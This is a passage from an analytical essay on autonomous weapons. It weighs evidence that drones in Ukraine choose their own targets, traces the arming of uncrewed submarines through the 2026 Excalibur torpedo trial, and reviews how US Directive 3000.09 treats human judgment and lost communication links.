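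Other reports also leave it unclear whether the drones chose their own targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position at night and coordinated the timing of their strike among themselves. That didn't require them to choose the target, and it is unclear from Firstpost's account of the report whether a person had already picked the position. Fedorov announced in May 2025 that a larger "mothership" drone could carry two FPV drones up to 300 km and find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was because tests were still under way.

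The claim about Chasiv Yar is more explicit, but it comes from Aero Center, a company that sells drones. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London.

The most authoritative claim about Ukraine came from Fedorov, who told the New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months. According to Antena 3, he said the drones had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians.

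He was in a good position to know, because he ran the defence ministry until President Zelensky dismissed him on 17 July. He is also an unusually keen supporter of the technology, and called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" in the May profile. Fuel depots do not move, so in those attacks the drones may have chosen only which fuel tank to hit. Finding military equipment, which often moves, would have required a real search.

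Ukraine may have planned a much larger operation to ground flights around Moscow and put pressure on people close to the Kremlin, according to a report in The Atlantic relayed by Thomas (2026) in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*. Two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming. Preparations reportedly stopped in July 2026, and a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project had existed. A thousand drones a night would have been more than four times Ukraine's launch rate for long-range drones in March 2026.

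### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best evidence of a drone choosing its own target comes from a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia, about 14 km from the front. The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood and foam that costs about $300 and flies at up to 80 km/h, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*.

Before anybody died, Serhiy Beskrestnov, the radio specialist and by then also an adviser to the defence minister, had reported that one of these drones, a Molniya with no control antenna, had hit a Ukrainian facility. The drone carried only a camera and a computer. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes him as saying that he had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train its neural network. On 3 July 2026 he wrote that Russia had begun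 using the autonomous version widely around Zaporizhzhia.

On 6 July about six Molniyas flew towards the city. One was heading for a petrol station when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

The introduction to LB.ua's interview says that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone chose its own target, but does not identify the analysts. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, attributes the finding to drone experts, Ukrainian military commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city.

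They reported four main findings:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- Each had an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted, and it held images of the terrain for navigation.
- Its code showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

Antena 3 adds that none of the drones in the group emitted radio signals, citing the region's military governor, the city's air defence commander and an air defence team on duty that day.

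Journalists could check only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them the remains of two other Molniyas that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins, but it could not tell what Russia's software did with them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The evidence about that drone therefore rests on Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral, though they are probably right.

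Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports a different onboard computer in a Molniya that Ukrainians recovered before the strike. Russia may have tried more than one design, or somebody may have misidentified a part.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* includes that condition, but Tom's Hardware left it out. Russia's defence ministry had not commented on the autonomous Molniyas when Beskrestnov's warning appeared in early July.

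Even if every finding is correct, the drone's choice may have been narrow. Kramer writes that people had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would pick the exact object to hit. If so, the software chose only between a few tanks and pumps. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

But Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, a translation of a second New York Times article, reports that the computers could also recognise petrol stations on their own. In principle, people could give such a drone only a district and let it choose between the stations there.

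The deaths are also weak evidence of how well the drone chooses targets. It killed three people because it flew into a building, not because it selected them, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. It may not have picked a tank before it hit the building. Kramer's statement that it was "most likely" aiming for propane tanks appears to be an inference from the drone's training.

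The city's defenders seem to believe that the drones recognise objects. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and put up about 240 miles (390 km) of netting. The netting would stop any drone, but the sheeting would help only against a drone that looks for propane tanks, or perhaps against a human pilot looking for them.

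### What wreckage and video can show

Target lock and target choice can use the same camera, computer and explosive charge. They differ in whether a person or the weapon selected the target, and that may leave no physical trace.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna or cable | nobody picked a target during the flight | whether people loaded coordinates, or a picture of one object, before launch |
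| No radio signals | no pilot was watching video by radio | whether a pilot was watching through a fibre-optic cable |
| Camera and AI computer | the drone processed images on board | whether it did so to navigate, to follow a target or to choose one |
| Stored terrain images | it could navigate without satellites | how it selected its target |
| List of object types in the code | it could tell some kinds of object apart | whether it searched for them, refined its aim or only showed them to a pilot |
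| Video of the last few seconds | something steered the drone towards the object | whether a pilot, a lock or a search was responsible |

The New York Times acknowledges that a missing antenna proves nothing by itself, because people could have programmed the whole route. As Antena 3 translates it, the article then argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. That does not follow, because a drone could use the same chip to navigate by matching terrain. The list of object types is much better evidence, especially in a drone that cannot show its detections to a pilot.

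The best evidence would be the instructions that people loaded before the flight and a record of what the software detected and when it began its attack. These would show whether the drone was looking for one particular tank or for any tank, and over how large an area.

The Molniya's missing antenna rules out a pilot clicking on a target in flight, but an antenna on a wrecked drone would not prove that a pilot had done so. Kokhanovskyy's drones supposedly had a link and cut it themselves, and a Bumblebee that flew without a pilot may look exactly like one that had a pilot.

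Video can be equally misleading. If a drone turns from one truck to another, the pilot may have changed his mind, the target lock may have slipped, or the software may have selected the second truck. An army can publish the footage with whichever explanation suits it, whether it wants to boast about autonomy or deny it.

### Who approves attacks in Ukraine

Most of the evidence suggests that people still approve nearly all Ukrainian attacks. CSIS found that soldiers could override the autonomous functions and that people still made the decisions to attack. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was "still missing". A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard told the same outlet that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and he expected its use to grow within 18 months.

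Statements from 2026 mostly agree. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of a January New York Times report, describes drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone, which is ordinary target lock. In the May profile, Fedorov looked forward to machines that could make lethal decisions "some day". He also faced resistance inside the army, where some commanders thought his talk of a rapid move to robotic warfare had little to do with life in the trenches.

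But if Fedorov described the tests in Crimea correctly, they must have happened around this time. Kyiv's official position that it fields no such weapons can still be true if "field" means regular use rather than tests. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS, so it is hard to say exactly what that position rules out. Beskrestnov, while advising the ministry, said more directly that autonomous target selection was in the early stages of combat testing in both Ukraine and Russia.

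The officials in Zaporizhzhia also describe the Russian flights from May to July as tests, which is hard to reconcile with Beskrestnov's claim of wide use. Whichever account is right, people in both armies seem to have authorised some drones to choose a target, at least within a small area.

### How much of this jamming explains

The use of target lock by both sides is well documented, and jamming is a major reason for it. Russia's portable jammers protect a radius of only about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, so a pilot can lock on from just outside that range. The use of terrain matching is also well documented, and jamming of satellite navigation explains most of that use.

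The case for jamming as the cause is weaker for choosing a target than for following one. The best evidence on target choice is the code in the Molniyas, and nearly everything else is a claim by a maker, a soldier or an official. At top speed, a Molniya takes about ten and a half minutes to cover the 14 km from the front to Zaporizhzhia, which is a long time to go without a link in a jammed area. But a petrol station does not move, so the Russians could have picked one tank at the station from a photograph before launch and loaded its image. Jamming gave them a reason to remove the link, but they did not need software that looks for any tank in order to do so.

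Distance does not explain it either, since 14 km is within the usual range of a fibre-optic drone, but cost might. The cheapest Jetson Orin computer is $249, while 20 km of fibre cost $600 to $670 in March 2026. The computer still nearly doubles the price of a $300 drone, but it adds far less weight than a spool of cable.

Removing the link also has advantages unrelated to jamming. Many Ukrainian drone detectors work by picking up radio signals, and Beskrestnov warned that they would not detect these Molniyas. The other side also has no pilot near the front to hunt.

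The Russians may have wanted a convenient place to test weapons that choose their own targets. Petrol stations do not move, propane tanks look much alike, and reconnaissance drones over the city could film the results. This is a guess, and Kramer reports that it is unclear why Russia chose these targets. But the tests would help Russia prepare for attacks on trucks or air defence vehicles, which people cannot pick out before launch because they will have moved.

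For Ukraine, the supply of soldiers probably matters at least as much as jamming. In an interview after his dismissal, Fedorov said that robots and drones should fight wherever possible to save soldiers' lives, according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. The reported plan for Moscow also makes more sense as a way to manage large numbers of drones, because even if one person could handle 45 in 15 minutes, a thousand arriving together would need more than 20 people and a satellite link to every drone.

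The clearest case so far of a drone choosing its own target is one that people sent to a petrol station. If jamming were the main cause of such choices, the clearest cases should be drones hunting moving vehicles in heavily jammed areas, where neither a pilot nor a stored picture can help. Such drones may exist, but they would be hard to identify from their wreckage.

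## Arming uncrewed submarines, 2022 to 2026

Drones over Ukraine carried explosives years before anyone claimed that one had chosen its own target, whereas UUVs operated autonomously before they were armed. UUVs have surveyed the seabed out of contact for decades, but neither Britain nor the United States had fired a torpedo from one until 13 September 2026. Those now in service still mostly gather data and bring it back, though several navies are developing others that would carry weapons.

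### What UUVs do in service

Submarines have started to carry smaller UUVs on deployment. Defence Industries' *REMUS 620 Validated for Torpedo Tube Deployment*, a release from the American shipbuilder HII, reports that the attack submarine USS Delaware made the first launch and recovery of a UUV through a torpedo tube on a forward deployment. Recovery is harder than launch because the UUV has to find a submerged submarine and enter a tube little more than half a metre wide. Naval News' *US Navy continues AUV* (2025) describes a later test in which a UUV docked inside a submerged tube and then reversed out, and reports that the US Navy is speeding up this work.

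The Royal Navy has launched and recovered a UUV from an Astute-class submarine in the Mediterranean, its second such trial according to Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Completes 2nd Trial of SSN UUV Launch-and-Recovery Capability Development*. The Royal Navy (2025) says the vehicles are intended for underwater reconnaissance, underwater communications and seabed warfare. "Seabed warfare" could include damaging an enemy's cables as well as guarding one's own. But cables don't move, so a person can choose one as a target before launch.

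Launching a UUV from a submarine makes return-to-report missions easier. A UUV released 20 nautical miles from its survey area gets there in under seven hours at 3 knots, then delivers its data to people already nearby. It probably takes up space in the submarine's torpedo room, which suggests that the submarine's commanders value the data quite highly. Closer to shore, American sailors use smaller UUVs to look for mines.

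Some newer vehicles decide for themselves when to report. BAE Systems, a British arms company, built the Herne, an extra-large vehicle for inspecting undersea infrastructure, covert surveillance and helping to find submarines. According to Shephard Media's *First UK autonomous XL military submarine is put through in-water testing*, the Herne can judge whether to surface immediately with a discovery or stay where it is. Surfacing for a trivial discovery exposes the vehicle needlessly, but staying down delays news of an important one. An armed UUV would need the same judgement to decide when to ask a person for permission to fire.

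Most of the uncrewed craft that attacked ships in this period travelled on the surface. Ukraine's explosive boats have sunk or damaged several Russian warships in the Black Sea since 2022, including the missile corvette Ivanovets in early 2024. Their operators steer them over satellite links while watching video from the boat. These attacks show how much uncrewed craft can do against a navy, but they provide little evidence about delegation underwater, because a submerged vehicle lacks such a link.

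The main claim of an underwater attack came in December 2025, when Ukraine's security service announced that its "Sub Sea Baby" drones had hit a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Russia denied that the submarine was damaged. The security service did not explain in its announcement how it controlled the drones. Operators may have steered them using antennas above the water for much of the way, or the drones may have followed a programmed route. Because the submarine was moored, a person could have picked it before launch, so the attack is not evidence that a UUV chose a target.

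### Minelaying and who chooses the target

Orca, the US Navy's XLUUV, is about 26 metres long with its payload section, and Boeing advertises a range of 6,500 nautical miles. The Navy started the programme because it needed a way to lay mines. In 2022 GAO found that Orca was at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered the first vehicle, a test vehicle, in December 2023.

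The Navy is developing Hammerhead, a moored torpedo mine similar to CAPTOR, and has planned for Orca to carry it. Orca would release the mines and leave, and each mine would then select which submarine to attack.

Orca would not need authority to attack without human approval, but the Hammerhead mines it lays would. A navy could therefore truthfully promise never to let a UUV choose a target and still fill a strait with mines that choose their own. Limiting UUVs to minelaying restricts where machines choose targets, because the mines stay in place, but a person still does not approve each attack.

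Laying mines from an uncrewed submarine also makes it harder to know where the mines are, which is one of the safeguards that make minefields tolerable. An Orca that estimates its position from its own movement might be wrong by 0.5 percent of the distance travelled, or 5 nautical miles after 1,000. If a Hammerhead mine had the same reach as CAPTOR, about 4 nautical miles, its charted position would then lie outside the area it threatened.

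Orca could correct its position error before releasing the mines by raising an antenna for a satellite fix or by comparing the shape of the seabed with an existing map. Raising the antenna would expose it near an enemy coast. If it stayed silent on the trip home, which would take about two weeks at 3 knots, its owners would have to wait until it arrived to learn where the mines had gone and whether all of them had left the vehicle.

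The best moment for a human decision is probably just before release, because Orca can still turn round with the mines on board. A navy could require it to come up near the area and wait for a final order, so that commanders could cancel the release if there had been a ceasefire or a change of plan during the journey. Once Orca has laid the mines and left, disabling them requires either a timer or the kind of remote control that the National Research Council wanted for minefields in 2001.

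### The trial of 13 September 2026

XV Excalibur is a much smaller XLUUV than Orca. It is 12 metres long, displaces 19 tonnes and comes from MSubs in Plymouth. The Royal Navy (2025) unveiled it in May 2025 after a three-year programme, Project Cetus. According to Naval Today's *UK’s first uncrewed submarine delivered* (2026), the programme was meant to build "trust in autonomy" and to test military payloads and missions. At the unveiling, the navy said in a text reposted by Black Belt News Network that Excalibur, as a demonstrator, "will not perform operational duties".

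A US Navy office for rapid weapons development approved arming the submarine in February 2026, under the name Project Broadsword, and the firing took place less than seven months later. OKDIARIO's *Primera vez para el Reino Unido y EEUU*, which draws on statements from both navies, reports that the last stage was a three-week experiment. The experiment, which the British side also called Trial Iron, was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States.

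The weapon was a Mk 48, the heavyweight torpedo that American submarines carry. It is 19 feet (5.8 metres) long, which was too long for Excalibur's payload bay, according to the British site Navy Lookout, cited by Military Times. Excalibur also has no torpedo tubes, so engineers hung the torpedo under the hull, and video of the launch appears to show it leaving a cradle there.

TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* gives the torpedo's weight as about 3,700 pounds (1.7 tonnes), nearly a tenth of Excalibur's displacement. A cylinder with the torpedo's length and 21-inch diameter displaces about 1.3 tonnes of seawater, so releasing the torpedo would leave Excalibur about 350 kg too light. It would start to rise unless it took on water or used its fins to stay down. The same change would have little effect on a crewed submarine of several thousand tonnes. The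 Royal Navy acknowledges, in an account relayed by OKDIARIO, that neither the torpedo nor the XLUUV was designed to work this way.

The US Navy said that the trial "validated the mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of the weapon. This probably means that the cradle held and released the torpedo safely, the torpedo received power and data while attached, and the two machines' computers could exchange the settings needed for a launch. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) also describes work focused on the interfaces between the weapon and Excalibur. Getting these connections to work is a real obstacle to arming a UUV, and the engineers seem to have overcome it quickly.

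The trial tested much less of what happens in an attack. The torpedo was an inert, recoverable exercise version. The British government called the event a "live firing", which is accurate only in the sense that the vehicle launched a real torpedo. OKDIARIO reports that neither navy disclosed whether there was a target. Nothing published suggests that Excalibur searched for a ship, identified one or decided whether to attack it.

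The model of torpedo is uncertain. The Royal Navy is reported to have identified it as a Mod 4, while The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* identifies it as a Mod 7, the latest version. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) describes the launch as the first by either Britain or the United States, which leaves open whether another country had done it earlier without announcing it.

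### Who gave the order to fire

The two navies did not say in their announcements who ordered the launch or what link carried the order. OKDIARIO notes that neither navy explained how Excalibur was controlled during the firing. The Maritime Executive reports that the torpedo was "fired remotely" but gives no source for this. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* mentions a specialist management system fitted to Excalibur "to fire and control" the torpedo, but a person elsewhere could have triggered that system.

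The launch could have started in three plausible ways. A person may have sent the order during the run, by cable, by sound or through an antenna at the surface. People may have programmed the launch beforehand for a certain time or place. Or software may have started it when readings from the submarine's sensors met some condition. A software trigger seems unlikely for a first firing, since the people responsible for the range would want to be able to stop it. An order sent during the run seems most likely, because a test range can have boats and hydrophones close by, but a launch ordered that way would not show that the same link would work in wartime.

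Excalibur's best-known demonstration of remote control does not settle the matter either. In August 2025, Janes reported, operators in Australia controlled it in British waters, more than 16,000 km away. Satellites and cables on land can carry a command that far in a fraction of a second, but getting it through the last few metres of seawater is harder. The Maritime Executive notes that it is unclear what technology the operators used. Unless a relay passed the commands on by sound, Excalibur probably had an antenna at or above the surface when it received them.

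If a UUV fired a Mk 48, the torpedo's guidance wire would lead back to the UUV's computer, so a person would be in control only if the UUV itself had a working link to an operator. When an American submarine sank the Iranian warship IRIS Dena with a Mk 48 in March 2026, any wire led back to a crew.

### Project CUTLASS

The next phase, Project CUTLASS, will use the Dive-XL, an XLUUV from the American company Anduril. The US Navy's announcement lists its subjects as data on fitting payloads, "command and control architectures", and "tactical employment scenarios". Command and control covers who may give the vehicle an order and how the order reaches it, which the two navies did not explain for Broadsword. Tactical employment covers how a navy would use the vehicle in a fight.

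CUTLASS is thus more relevant to delegation than the torpedo launch was. The Dive-XL can travel more than 2,000 miles, according to UNIAN's *Британський підводний дрон запустив смертоносну торпеду Mark 48*, a Ukrainian summary of a Forbes article. At 3 knots, that would take three to four weeks. Cables and safety boats can keep a person in control on a test range, but not on a patrol of that length.

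According to OKDIARIO, the Royal Navy presents the September launch as the first in a series of trials led by the United States. The declared aim is to bring torpedo-firing UUVs into operational use, but there is no date for this. Vice Admiral Seiko Okano, who runs the American office that approved Broadsword, said the navy would not wait ten years for a single purpose-built vehicle. Fitting an existing torpedo to an existing XLUUV is consistent with that position. It is also a cheap way to test whether the idea is any good, so the trials don't commit either navy to buying armed UUVs.

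### Australia, China and Russia

Australia has gone further in its stated aims. In September 2025 its government announced a A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, which are closely related to the Dive-XL, and listed their roles as intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike. It did not say what weapon the Ghost Shark would use or who would approve a launch. The AUKUS countries agreed in May 2026 to develop payloads that would fit each other's UUVs, according to Military Times. A weapon that works on the Dive-XL could therefore reach the Ghost Shark fairly quickly.

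China has published less about its intentions. It showed large UUVs at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, in a formation that state media described as including an uncrewed minelaying system. OKDIARIO reports that China is building a mother ship to launch underwater drones up to 45 metres long. If a vehicle of that length had the same proportions as Excalibur, it would displace about 1,000 tonnes, as much as a small crewed submarine. A vehicle that large could carry torpedoes, but it could equally carry batteries, sensors or mines, and its size does not show whether a person or the vehicle itself would choose the target.

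Russia's Poseidon has a much clearer purpose. It is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and a submarine is meant to launch it at a coastal target across an ocean. People set the target before launch. At 50 knots, a Poseidon would take 100 hours to travel 5,000 nautical miles, and it would have to navigate and avoid obstacles with little or no contact with operators.

Poseidon is therefore the undersea equivalent of Ukraine's long-range drones, which also fly alone for hours to places that people chose. Its long journey creates a different danger, because a government might change its mind or agree to a ceasefire on the second day, and the order to cancel might not get through. Having people choose the target would not help much in that case.

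The table compares the declared roles of these vehicles with what is known about target choice.

| Vehicle | Declared role | Weapon | Who or what chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herne (BAE Systems) | surveillance, inspection, support for anti-submarine warfare | none declared | people, after it reports |
| Orca (United States) | minelaying and other payloads | Hammerhead mine, planned | the mine, within an area that people choose |
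| Excalibur (Britain) | experiments | exercise Mk 48 torpedo | no target disclosed |
| Dive-XL in CUTLASS (United States and partners) | trials of payloads, command and tactics | not announced | not announced |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | surveillance, reconnaissance and strike | not announced | not announced |
| Large Chinese UUVs | minelaying, for at least one displayed system | mines, possibly others | unknown |
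| Poseidon (Russia) | nuclear attack | nuclear warhead | people, before launch |

So navies want UUVs for more than sensing, even though most UUVs in service do little else. But no navy in the table has announced that a torpedo-armed UUV will choose which ship to attack.

### Keeping a person's approval

A person can choose the target for an armed UUV. The UUV could surface to request instructions, request them from a crewed submarine nearby, attack a target that a person picked before launch, or wait for a broadcast order. Each option has a drawback that is most serious in different situations.

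**Surfacing for approval** gives the person the best view of the target, because a mast camera and a satellite link can deliver a picture in seconds. But the UUV has to expose itself close to an enemy warship, and it may lose track of the ship as it rises. Near the surface it also risks jamming, as a drone over Ukraine does, because it relies on a satellite link. If the target is a submerged submarine, the mast camera can't show it.

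Whether there is time to ask depends largely on the torpedo. In the worst case, the target sails directly away while the UUV waits. The torpedo can still catch it if

distance at detection ≤ R − v × (t + R ÷ V)

where R is the torpedo's range, V is its speed, v is the ship's speed and t is the time from detection to firing. Take a ship at 15 knots and a wait of 20 minutes. A torpedo that runs 20 km (10.8 nautical miles) at 55 knots can still catch any ship that was within about 2.9 nautical miles when the UUV detected it. If approval takes only 10 minutes, that distance rises to 5.4 nautical miles. After about 31 minutes it falls to zero.

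CAPTOR's shorter-ranged torpedo could not catch the ship after a 20-minute wait, no matter how close the ship was when the wait began. A heavyweight torpedo like the Mk 48 makes human approval more practical because its longer range gives people more time to decide. It also lets an unsupervised UUV threaten far more ships, so a navy that fits one could be planning for either human approval or unsupervised attack.

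An officer aboard a nearby crewed submarine could approve an attack without either vessel surfacing. The UUV would send a short text report by sound, and the officer would reply with a coded order. The officer might also hear the target on the submarine's own sonar, which is usually much better than a small UUV's. In that case, the officer would not depend entirely on the UUV's identification.

But the reply could give away the submarine, whose crew try hard to stay silent. A submarine within 10 km of the UUV could also often reach the target with its own torpedo. The main reason to use the UUV would be that launching a torpedo is noisy, and the enemy would search around the UUV instead of the submarine. However, this requires a crewed submarine for every attack, and navies are short of submarines. A fibre-optic cable would let the two communicate silently, but it would tether the UUV to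 the submarine.

An uncrewed submarine needs no communications link during the mission if its target is picked before launch. This approach suits attacks on a pier or a moored ship. It fails if the ship has sailed, and it becomes dangerous if a hospital ship has taken the same berth.

A person could also choose a particular ship as a moving target and load its sound signature into the UUV. In principle the person still chooses the target, but the UUV must recognise that ship days later among others of the same class. If the instruction changes from "this frigate" to "frigates like this one", the UUV selects the target instead. That change could be a single line in the mission file, and outside observers would be unable to detect it.

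**A broadcast order** would come from shore by low-frequency radio. The UUV could wait near a strait with its weapons locked until it received a coded order to attack. A channel carrying 50 bits per second would take four seconds to deliver a 200-bit order, which is long enough to specify a ship type, a bearing and an expiry time. If the UUV missed the order, it would not fire. This is much safer than giving permission before launch and relying on a cancellation, because missing the cancellation would lead to an unwanted attack.

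But the UUV cannot report what is in front of it without revealing itself, so an aircraft, a satellite or a line of seabed sensors would have to find the warship first. The UUV would then be little more than a torpedo launcher already in position.

Better navigation could make some of these arrangements harder to sustain. Excalibur carries a quantum clock called Tiqker, which, according to The Maritime Executive, allows accurate navigation for much longer without outside help. A UUV that has to surface every day to check its position can collect new orders at the same time, but one that navigates well enough to stay down for a month loses those opportunities unless its owners require them.

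### Caution and impatience

In January 2026 Furgolle judged that full autonomy underwater was still at an early stage and that navies were cautious about it. The Excalibur trial eight months later does not contradict his view of the technology, because a UUV can release a torpedo correctly without being able to tell a frigate from a ferry. The trial does suggest that the British and American navies have become less cautious about putting weapons on UUVs. Whether they have become less cautious about letting a UUV decide to use those weapons is a separate question, which also depends on national policy.

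The officers in charge want armed UUVs soon. According to OKDIARIO, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, called the result a credible combat capability and argued that uncrewed vessels working with crewed ships and submarines would add fighting power and reduce the risk to sailors. Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who directs the US Navy's submarine programmes, called the launch an important first step towards more lethal autonomous undersea systems. Lieutenant Commander David Iwanek, the British director of the trial, thought it opened the way to a large increase in undersea lethality.

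"Credible combat capability" is a generous description of a single inert torpedo fired from an experimental vehicle with no announced target. Still, the case for arming UUVs is fairly strong. *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026) describes the new capabilities as a complement to crewed vessels. A nuclear-powered submarine takes years to build and carries about a hundred people, so a navy can't quickly get more of them. If a 19-tonne vehicle can get a heavyweight torpedo into firing position, an enemy has to worry about attacks from many more places.

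Like the older arguments for replacing crews, these arguments do not require the UUV to choose its target, so an advocate of armed UUVs could consistently oppose delegating lethal authority to them.

Seawater and jamming are harder to separate as causes when a UUV is meant to stand in for an absent submarine. Trevithick (2026), in *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K*, suggests that armed UUVs could help fill gaps in submarine coverage. In such a gap, no crewed submarine is close enough to approve an attack, so the UUV would have to surface, wait for somebody else to find the target and broadcast an order, or limit itself to targets picked before launch. If the enemy controls the air and the surface there, the first two options become much less reliable, and a passing warship is unlikely to be one that a person picked weeks earlier. Seawater would put the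 most pressure on a navy to let the UUV decide in these conditions.

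## Rules on attacking without contact, 2012 to 2026

The most detailed public rules on autonomous attack are American. The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive neither bans weapons from choosing their own targets nor requires a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does one or the other.

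In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an American officer who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise an engagement. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters deliberately left out "human in the loop". The directive does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz reads this as allowing a commander to exercise that judgment before launch, by authorising a missile that will search for its own target and cannot be recalled. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate, or who decides.

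### Classes of weapon and the senior review

The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, as in the ICRC's definition, can select and attack targets by itself. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop them before they do unacceptable damage.

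The term "specific target groups" had caused much confusion, so the Pentagon defined it in 2023. A particular flotilla of enemy ships counts as a group, but a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. A weapon that locks onto a target chosen by a person is thus semi-autonomous, and one that chooses its own target is autonomous unless it picks from a group that an officer has selected, such as one ship from a flotilla.

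Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design and planned use account for the risk to anything that is not a target, and that it will finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the attack or get further instructions, so a UUV that has to stay silent can only end the attack.

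Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time or geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a month-long patrol of a large sea could comply if the commander intended it.

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, does not cover a UUV that defends itself while out of contact, because an operator must be able to intervene.

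### The lost-link clause

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, with "degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select and attack a target that no authorised person had already selected.

The 2023 version does not include this clause. Its nearest wording lets a semi-autonomous weapon skip the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon.

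Neither version bans a drone that attacks what its pilot picks while the link works but searches for targets itself when a jammer cuts the link. Despite the change, both require approval from the three officials, though for different reasons. In 2012 the drone would have failed the condition for skipping the senior review. Since 2023 it has needed approval because it has an autonomous mode.

The clause did more to guard against accidents, such as a software fault that makes a drone switch targets when the link fails, even though nobody intended it to search. In 2012 designers had a specific duty to prevent this. Now they have only a general duty to minimise failures, including those that jamming causes, which under the 2023 text means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

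It is uncertain whether the 2023 text was still in force in December 2026. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public since. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

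### Three weapons under the 2023 text

An FPV drone with target lock is semi-autonomous, and is the easiest weapon to classify. The directive explicitly allows semi-autonomous weapons to use terminal guidance (onboard steering over the last stretch) towards a target that an operator has selected. The drone remains semi-autonomous if a jammer cuts the link after the pilot selects a target, or if the lock fails and slips onto another truck. But if programmers add a fallback that looks for the nearest truck whenever the lock slips, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review.

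A UUV sent against one identified ship is also semi-autonomous, provided an officer picks the ship and the UUV attacks no other. The definition doesn't limit how far ahead of the attack the officer may choose the ship. The directive also covers weapons that find their target after launch, if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the sensor's view when the sensor switches on. A crew can do that for a moored frigate, but not for one that has been at sea for days. If the UUV cannot distinguish that frigate from others of the same class, it is searching for a type of ship, and officials should treat it as autonomous.

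A UUV set to attack any submarine in an area is clearly autonomous, because "submarine" is a type of target. It needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, but officials are free to give it. A moored Hammerhead mine carrying the same torpedo and the same library of sounds would need neither approval, because the directive does not apply to mines.

| Weapon | What a person selects | Class | Senior review |
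|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with target lock | one object, seconds before impact | semi-autonomous | no |
| UUV sent against a moored ship | one ship, before launch | semi-autonomous | no |
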